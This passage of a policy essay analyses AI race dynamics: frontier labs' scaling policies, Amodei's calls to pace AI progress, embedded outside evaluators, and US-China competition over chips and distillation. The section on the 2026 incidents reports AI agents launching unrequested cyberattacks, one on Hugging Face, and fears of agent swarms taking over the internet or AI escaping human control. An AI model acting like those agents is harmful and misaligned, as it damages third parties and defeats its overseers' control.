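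Anthropic kept this restraint private, so no competitor could copy it. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had heard rumours of an Anthropic chatbot before they told staff to launch their own within weeks. If so, OpenAI hurried to beat a company that was delaying its release. But announcing the delay might not have helped, because it would have confirmed that Anthropic had a product nearly ready to sell.

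### How written safety policies spread

In September 2023 Anthropic published a "responsible scaling policy", which defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards the company would need at each level. It also committed to pausing training if its safeguards fell behind its models. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that "within a few months" the other companies "all followed suit". The other companies' publication dates support part of this claim.

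| Company | Published its own policy | Months after Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 8 |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI (in draft) | February 2025 | 17 |

OpenAI followed within a few months. But four companies that published in a single month had a different reason. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies had promised governments that they would publish such policies before the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Google DeepMind published days before the Seoul summit. OpenAI had another prompt too, because the British government had asked leading developers to set out their safety policies before the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023.

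Anthropic may still have influenced the later policies through the governments. The Seoul promises had the same structure as Anthropic's policy, with thresholds for dangerous capabilities and matching safeguards, and officials can more easily ask for something that a company already does.

A written policy places little burden on a company until a model reaches one of the policy's thresholds, and each company chose its own thresholds. The spread of these policies therefore shows that rivals will copy an easy precaution, especially when governments ask for it. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would copy a company that delayed a model.

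### Promises that depend on rivals

Some of these policies include rules for responding to competitors. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it reduce its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

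Anthropic had adopted a similar clause in October 2024. The company reasoned that if another company was already endangering the world, any extra risk from Anthropic would be small. Glover's weapons scientist makes the same excuse, and it may be true of each company separately without being true of all of them together. OpenAI's condition limits the problem, because a company that must stay safer than its most careless rival can't lower its standards to that rival's level.

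In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its promise to pause on its own. In a passage quoted by Futurism, it argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards. "The developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", it wrote, and the paused developer's safety research would fall out of date. TIME reported that Anthropic promised in the new policy to match or surpass competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

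Anthropic's policy comes close to a public statement of how it will respond to rivals. It will become more cautious if they do, but it will stop before them only if it is in the lead. If two companies with this rule were level, neither would have to stop, however great the danger. The argument for dropping the old promise also assumes that careless developers will keep building whatever Anthropic does. It would be weaker if some of them were building mainly because Anthropic was.

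### From the July statement to the second essay

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development. They wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI development. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Such knowledge matters to any company that would stop once enough others did, but the signatories didn't commit their employers to anything.

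That summer a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, including one on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic had less severe incidents. Fortune (2026) reported that by early September both companies had temporarily paused some work and tightened their controls. OpenAI added monitoring that alerts staff to worrying activity and automatically stops the activity if they can't resolve the alert within 30 minutes. Anthropic built a similar system and cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters. Since April, it had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work.

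On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's, but more capable, could take over the entire internet.

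Amodei proposed three steps:

- Each company gives outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, so that they can check whether it is keeping its safety commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever others did. The other two need partners.

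*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives a timeline of the reactions to Dario Amodei's essay, which appeared at 10 a.m. in Washington. An hour later Musk, who runs SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), wrote "Dario is right." At 12:30 p.m. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct. Altman also called the evaluators a great idea and said that OpenAI would do the same, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

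Musk's agreement is weak evidence of restraint. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training the most powerful models for six months, and that July he announced xAI. Amodei thought the 2023 proposal made little sense, because researchers could not learn much about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones of the time.

Late that night David Sacks, the White House adviser, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know it was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that favour the companies they regulate. Amodei had asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that rivals could discuss safety. Altman welcomed federal standards but said OpenAI needn't wait for legislation or an exemption, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*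 (2026).

Sacks was right that a company needs nobody's permission to let evaluators in or to delay its own model. His challenge is weaker against the second step, because an agreement between competitors to limit how fast they improve their products could break competition law. The companies therefore had a real legal reason to involve the government.

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) asked Congress in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* to require risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators, and to limit recursive self-improvement and the general pace of AI. This time he also announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training) for its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest.

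### What the companies had done by December

| Promise or proposal | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic gives evaluators employee-like access | Under way since October, with findings published in November |
| OpenAI does the same | Four pilot projects with narrower access |
| American companies accept a common limit on pace | Amodei was still asking Congress for one |
| Anthropic postpones its next model | Under way, for at least six weeks |

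On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models. Three weeks later the team published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The researchers could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep out confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

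This explanation shows a difficulty with using inspections to build trust. A company that wants its rivals to believe it is holding back has to reveal what it is doing, and if its methods are good, the rivals can use what they learn to go faster.

The evaluators, from METR, also estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely with the help of AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A company can admit evaluators as a precaution and still build as fast as it can.

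OpenAI took longer and offered less. On 16 November, it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months, with access limited to agreed subjects. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

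Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read staff's internal messages about their work. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

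The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) was glad that OpenAI had chosen credible partners without being forced to, but concluded in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the programme didn't meet Altman's promise. He noticed that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September, without mentioning what Altman had said on the 12th. The accord, which Anthropic had also signed, included a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators, so OpenAI might have started a similar programme even if Amodei had never written his essay.

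Anthropic is the clearest case of a company slowing its releases. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) added that some launches had slipped as a result. The pause will last until Anthropic has better systems for detecting misuse. The company was also moving more than 100 technical staff, including several of its most senior people working on capabilities, to alignment, security and safeguards.

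No rival is known to have matched Amodei's training delay, but he had announced it only days earlier. Hassabis had endorsed Amodei's direction in September, but the day before the announcement, Google DeepMind credited a leap in its Gemini models' abilities to self-improvement, the process Amodei most wanted to limit. Altman's specific promise was about evaluators, so OpenAI could keep it without postponing anything.

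Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, the delay would use up nearly half of it. He said the company would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. No security incident prompted the delay, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026).

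### What else could explain the agreement

All four companies had just seen the same alarming summer, so the events of 12 September may not have been simply a case of one company leading and three following. OpenAI and Anthropic were already pausing work ten days before Amodei's essay. Altman said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion inside OpenAI for weeks. He had already told Fortune, the day before the essay appeared, that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

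The summer's incidents could be a common cause of both companies' moves, like the cheap chips in the earlier example. Suppose the incidents alone gave OpenAI a 60% chance of inviting outside evaluators that autumn, and Anthropic's promise raised this to 90%. Anthropic would then deserve credit for 30 percentage points, but someone who saw only that OpenAI had followed might credit Anthropic with all 90.

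The incidents explain the details less well. Companies frightened by the same event could have chosen many different precautions, but Altman chose the one Amodei had proposed two and a half hours earlier. The essay probably determined what OpenAI promised and when, even if OpenAI was already inclined to promise something.

Public pressure was also growing. An Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a warning about the danger to humanity, the congressional elections were less than two months away, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban the most advanced AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it didn't choose. A company worried mainly about public opinion would gain more from making the promise than from keeping it in full. OpenAI's narrower programme is consistent with that motive, but also with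 a sincere wish for evaluators and a fear of leaks.

Sacks suspected commercial motives. The leading companies could gain from rules that smaller competitors would find expensive to follow, or from an agreement that kept every company in its current position. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would buy time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Restraint also may not hurt a company's standing with investors. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on 19 November, and ABC News reports that their price rose 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay. The shares may have risen for other reasons, but a rival couldn't tell from their price that Anthropic had given anything up. The six-week delay is stronger evidence of a sacrifice, because Anthropic can't get the time back if a competitor uses it.

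### The race to the top

Amodei calls his theory of why rivals copy precautions the "race to the top". He argues that a company that builds AI carefully can lead its competitors to be more careful in several ways. Competitors can adopt the safety techniques it publishes. Its risk reports help the public judge the whole industry. Its responsible practices also attract talented people, which gives other companies a reason to adopt them.

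Amodei says that when someone joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates have done this, he says, those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in the practice. He has sometimes seen the same effect with customers and the media.

On this account, a rival copies the practice when the recruits it would otherwise lose are worth more to it than what it gives up by adopting it. The rival doesn't have to care about safety or trust Anthropic. This makes the mechanism more robust than an exchange of favours, but it limits what rivals will copy. Publishing a safety policy or funding research into how models work may be worth it for a few excellent researchers. A company that stopped training models for a year to please the same researchers would risk losing its customers, and probably many of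 the researchers as well.

The evidence for the mechanism comes mostly from Amodei, who has an obvious stake in it. Being interested in a practice is also not the same as adopting it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may name the practices they think it wants to hear about, giving other companies a false idea of what recruits value.

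### Whether safety-minded laboratories sped up the race

People have repeatedly founded AI companies because they feared how others would build AI. Altman and Musk started OpenAI so that someone other than Google might build advanced AI first. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI at the end of 2020 because they thought its leaders weren't taking the dangers seriously enough, and founded Anthropic. Musk, who had also fallen out with OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023. Each new company gave the existing ones another competitor.

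Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic, by racing towards superintelligence in order to race to the top, encourages other companies to do both. He thinks this is a bad trade-off because he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". Amodei concedes part of the argument, writing that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that a company can still pull others upwards from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason for Anthropic not to push for the lead.

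Amodei answers that many companies and countries can build powerful AI, so what matters most is how they build it. A careful company could therefore make the total risk lower than if that company didn't exist. He points to occasions when Anthropic gave up revenue or part of its lead, such as when it delayed the first Claude. He argues that refusing to build would deprive people of great benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

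In Gan's illustration, adding a third laboratory raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75% if the newcomer races, but only to 57% if it slows almost to a halt. Even a very careful newcomer therefore leaves the risk slightly higher than if it had not joined. These figures don't account for the possibility that the newcomer's computing power would otherwise have gone to its rivals, which would make its joining look better.

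The case for having founded Anthropic is stronger the more of its researchers and investors would otherwise have gone to OpenAI or Google rather than stayed out of the field. They would not all have done the same. Anthropic's founders already worked at OpenAI, where Amodei had helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, the forerunners of ChatGPT. But Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November share sale, much more than a few departing researchers could have brought to a competitor, and some of that money might have gone to other industries.

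Commentators also disagree about what Anthropic should do now. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants the company to stop regardless of what its rivals do, and to use the decision to raise the alarm. Supporters call this position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander has argued against it, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, have criticised Alexander's case.

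Häggström criticizes another of the measures Amodei announced in November. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Häggström calculates that if AI escapes human control after six more generations, the waits would add only 84 days. Amodei calls the 14 days a small first step and an experiment, and suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days, at least to begin with. At least three quarters of the wait he thinks appropriate therefore depends on a rule that would also bind Anthropic's competitors.

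## How the United States and China respond to each other on AI

Congress could impose a waiting period on every American AI company, but not on Chinese ones. People who oppose slowing down often say that China will build superintelligence whatever the United States does. They are claiming both that China is trying to build it now and that it would keep trying if the United States held back. Evidence that China is trying now doesn't establish that it would continue, because that evidence comes from a period when the United States was building too.

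### What China is trying to build

The Chinese government's published plans are mostly about using AI. In 2017 it set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In August 2025 it called for adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 90% by 2030. Neither plan sets a date for AGI or superintelligence.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh reviewed the evidence and found little sign that the Chinese state was racing to AGI. Rendall and colleagues likewise wrote in October 2026 that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". The Council on Foreign Relations also thinks China is following a somewhat different strategy from the United States, "by choice or by necessity". If it is by necessity, China might change course once it has enough chips.

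Some Party writers don't think of AI as a potential superintelligence. Yang Jianlei (2026) argues in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI becomes, the more we need what?") that people want a technology that extends human abilities, not a separate mind, and blames the panic about machines replacing humans on poor understanding. A leader who agreed with Yang would see little reason either to race for superintelligence or to sign a treaty against it.

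Chinese companies are more ambitious. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that the final goal was self-improving superintelligence. Alibaba already planned to spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years. The blog post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, November 2026) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". The blogger's impression is that Chinese AI companies now take AGI seriously but mostly don't yet expect superintelligence.

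The first claim is partly true of the companies and much weaker for the state. Alibaba or Zhipu might still build superintelligence without a national programme, so people who fear Chinese superintelligence have little reason to feel reassured. But if the Chinese government hasn't yet decided to race, what the United States does could still influence its decision. This matters because, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, the case for racing assumes that somebody else is racing or is likely to start.

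### Whether Beijing fears losing control

In the stag hunt, China would hold back only if its leaders thought superintelligence was dangerous enough. The best recent evidence that some of them might is a mid-November 2026 article in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory. A digest by Qiushi's website, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What practical challenges face the global governance of AI?"), repeats the article's main warning that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that humans didn't expect and might even threaten human survival. It adds that no country can manage such risks alone.

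According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, called the article's language about existential risk the strongest to appear in so authoritative an outlet. Others doubt that the article signals a change of policy. Some may read it as the journal's own view, and some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发) more loosely, as something like a burst of intelligence. The article also doesn't call for slowing down.

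The rest of the digest supports a cautious reading. The warning about survival comes after others about deepfakes, attacks on power grids and autonomous weapons, and before a complaint that a few rich countries have 87% of the world's large models. The article's remedy is global governance in which developing countries have more say, which Beijing could want without wanting anyone to stop developing advanced AI.

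Beijing has also released a safety framework warning that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) found that Chinese policymakers were preparing for some of the dangers that worried Anthropic's researchers.

In an earlier essay on the same website, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"), the Chinese writer Zhong Yan (2026) accepted the danger but still rejected a halt. Writing after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Zhong quoted the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that humans completely lose control of AI. Zhong blamed the American preference for leaving AI to the market and asked leading companies to be prudent, but insisted that refusing to develop AI was never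 the answer.

In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) thinks Americans need to make China "properly scared". The *Qiushi* article suggests this is possible. But a frightened government can regulate its companies more closely while they keep building, which seems closer to what Beijing intends.

### How China has answered American pressure

In July 2025 the White House published an AI strategy with "Winning the Race" in its title. Three days later, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation at a conference in Shanghai. Beijing did not publicly declare a race of its own. But it had prepared for the conference long before the American strategy appeared, so the timing is weak evidence that Li's proposal was a response to it.

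Beijing was more hostile when Americans proposed slowing down. After Amodei published his pacing plan in September 2026, China dismissed Silicon Valley's alarm as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Thorbecke writes that Beijing saw the calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. Yet the same weekend, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay listing six main risks from AI, including a threat to the security of the political regime. Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) describes both reactions.

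The suspicion had some basis. Amodei promised that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing "the United States' lead in AI", which a Chinese official could fairly take as an invitation to stay in second place. The reaction shows that a request from American executives won't get China to slow down. But American companies hadn't slowed down themselves, so it doesn't show what China would do if they had.

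Chip controls have a longer record. In October 2022 the United States barred the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. China responded by spending more on its own chip industry, partly through a new state fund of 344 billion yuan in 2024, and by restricting exports of metals that chipmakers need. In December 2024 it banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States one day after Washington announced another round of controls. These measures show that China responds to American attempts to slow it down, but they don't show how it would respond to American restraint.

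Yang argues that such pressure helps China in the end, because a country that can't buy key components has to find its own way to design chips and software. But Yang also lists foreign control of high-end training chips among China's main bottlenecks. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem was the chip ban, not money. Controls can slow a country for years while strengthening its determination to do without the foreign supplier.

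Beijing's behaviour when Washington relaxed its chip export controls is harder to explain if China is racing at full speed. In July 2025 the Trump administration again allowed the American chipmaker Nvidia to sell China the H20, a weakened AI chip. Chinese regulators then discouraged companies from buying it, because they had security concerns and wanted to protect the domestic chip industry. A government that expected the AI race to be decided within a year or two would probably have let its companies buy as many chips as they could.

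Chinese progress in AI also influences the United States. When DeepSeek released a cheap and powerful model in January 2025, Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry. American officials now cite Chinese progress as a reason not to slow down, and Chinese writers cite American controls as a reason for self-reliance.

### What the two governments said in November 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI at two meetings that autumn. In September they agreed to set up a channel for talking about AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Within days Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He also ruled out combining the two countries' efforts, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

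They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI. Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's proposal and mentions no reply from Trump. It also reports that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between their countries, but does not say whether the plan will cover AI.

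Trump went further the next day, jacquesthibs reports, telling journalists that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Trump had thus gone from refusing to cooperate in September to announcing cooperation two months later, but neither government promised to slow down or described how it would check on the other.

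Their agreement on military decisions resembles one from November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments presumably wanted to keep that control anyway. As with Kennedy's test ban, the rivals agreed most easily to give up something neither badly wanted.

*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the issues still unresolved during the summit. Analysts told CNA that new American curbs on AI chips would test the goodwill between the two countries (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

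Nobody has observed how China responds to American restraint in building AI, because the United States as a country has never held back. Anthropic's decision to postpone its next model is too recent and too small to show how China would respond.

The legal scholar Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, predicts that China will reject any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He recommends that the United States threaten to throttle China's progress and offer a mutual slowdown as the alternative. If he is right, China might match a slowdown that gave it a chance of parity but refuse one that preserved the US lead. The official statements are consistent with this but don't confirm it.

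### How the leader helps its followers

China's progress can depend on American progress even if Chinese decisions don't, as in Gan's model. Researchers publish methods that others can copy. Companies can also use distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many thousands of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than working out how to create the abilities from scratch. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs that DeepSeek had distilled its models.

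*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American lead over China in AI research and development at a few months. Outsiders can compare only the models that companies let them use. If American companies keep their best models to themselves, as Anthropic has started to do, the measured lead may shrink while the real lead stays the same or grows.

Distillation can bring a follower close to the leader, but it is less useful for overtaking, because the leader's outputs can't demonstrate abilities the leader lacks. A company that depends on distillation would slow down if American companies stopped releasing their best models or got better at blocking it, even if American models kept improving.

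Chip controls affect the other part of China's progress, its own research. Parrack explains that more computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments at once and use more AI systems as researchers. A laboratory short of chips advances more slowly, so controls can widen the gap without changing what Chinese leaders want.

The United States therefore has to decide whether to build advanced AI and, separately, whether to restrict what China can buy and learn. The payoff table with the rows "we build" and "we hold back" leaves out the second choice.

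| | China can buy chips and learn from American models | The United States restricts both |
|---|---|---|
| **The United States builds** | Full speed with chip sales | Aschenbrenner's secure lead |
| **The United States holds back** | A pause with open trade | Amodei's pacing within the lead |

Trump moved towards the top left cell in December 2025, when he announced that his administration would license sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip to China. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, called the decision "nuts". Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* defended it, arguing that AI progress had levelled off, so strict controls might achieve little while shutting American firms out of the world's largest chip market. Progress in 2026 has undermined that premise, so by the same reasoning controls are now more valuable than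 they seemed a year ago.

Restricting China's access to chips makes an American slowdown safer but may make a joint one harder to negotiate. China would be slower to exploit a pause if it lacked chips, but its leaders would have more reason to think the pause was meant to lock in their disadvantage. Salib tries to avoid this problem by proposing conditional restrictions, which China could escape by agreeing to slow down.

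### How far the United States could slow down

Amodei argues that American companies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down more than that, the Chinese projects would pull ahead, and he thinks those projects would either lose control of their AI or use it to dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard (2026) quotes and criticises this argument in *The Race to What?*.

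That limit is exact only if China's speed doesn't depend on American progress. Suppose both countries now advance at the same rate, with the United States *L* months ahead, and a share *s* of China's progress comes from American work. If the United States then slows to a fraction *f* of its full speed, China's own research still contributes 1 − *s*, but American work contributes only *sf*. Each month, the gap closes by (1 − *s*) + *sf* − *f*, or (1 − *s*)(1 − *f*), months, and the United States falls another 1 − *f* months behind its original schedule. By the time China catches up, the American delay is *L*/(1 − *s*) months.

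| Share of Chinese progress that comes from American work | Delay before China catches up, with a 3-month lead | With a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 6 months | 12 months |
| 75% | 12 months | 24 months |

Amodei's limit is the top row. He also writes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. With a three-month lead, the United States could gain a year by slowing down alone only if China got three quarters of its progress from American work. Otherwise China would have to slow down too, by choice or because it lacked chips. The formula assumes that borrowing falls as soon as the leader slows, but Chinese developers could keep learning from existing American models for some time.

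Parrack thinks Amodei focuses on the wrong lead and that the real American advantage is in computing power, where the United States leads China by about nine to one. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much computing power as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack estimates would let it do research about 1.9 times as fast if their AI were equally capable. It could therefore match the Chinese laboratory's research speed with less than a third of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and serving customers. Parrack adds that slowing down may lose less time than it seems to, because accidents, failed training runs and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months.

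If the Chinese laboratory does research only about half as fast but the American lead isn't growing quickly, roughly 47% of Chinese progress must come from somewhere else, probably American work. On that assumption, an American laboratory that slowed to match Chinese research speed would still lose a three-month lead in about a year, because China would have both its own research and what it took from the United States. Parrack's plan therefore depends on stopping distillation and theft. Parrack accepts that the lead is "functionally illusory" if China can take much of it overnight, and wants to use the extra time to secure American laboratories.

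The plan also depends on the nine-to-one advantage lasting, which in turn depends on chip controls. Parrack considers the objection that China might reduce its disadvantage by pooling its computing power in one project while American companies keep theirs separate. The advantage also matters less if the first superintelligence would be decisive, because nine times as many ordinary AI workers might not help against it.

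The columnist Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, opposes any slowdown because a lost lead might be impossible to recover. In the Cold War, the United States could catch up in missiles by building more of them. But if better AI builds better AI, a country that falls behind may fall further behind with each generation. This is a serious objection to slowing down long enough to lose the lead, but a weaker one to giving up only part of it. The same self-improvement also makes people fear losing control of AI.

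Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that the effect of safety measures on the race is so small that "even the sign is uncertain". This is a good reply to people who cite China as a reason to oppose testing requirements, but it doesn't settle whether the United States could delay its most capable models by a year without losing the race.

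Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what the United States is supposed to be ahead in. China might have better robots and factories while the United States had the highest-scoring model, and neither advantage would automatically lead to military domination.

Bauschard also warns that a very large American lead might convince Beijing that it has little time left to act. He cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, which warned that Chinese leaders who thought American companies were close to AGI might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A table that lists only "builds" and "holds back" for the rival leaves out the possibility that China responds to American building with force.
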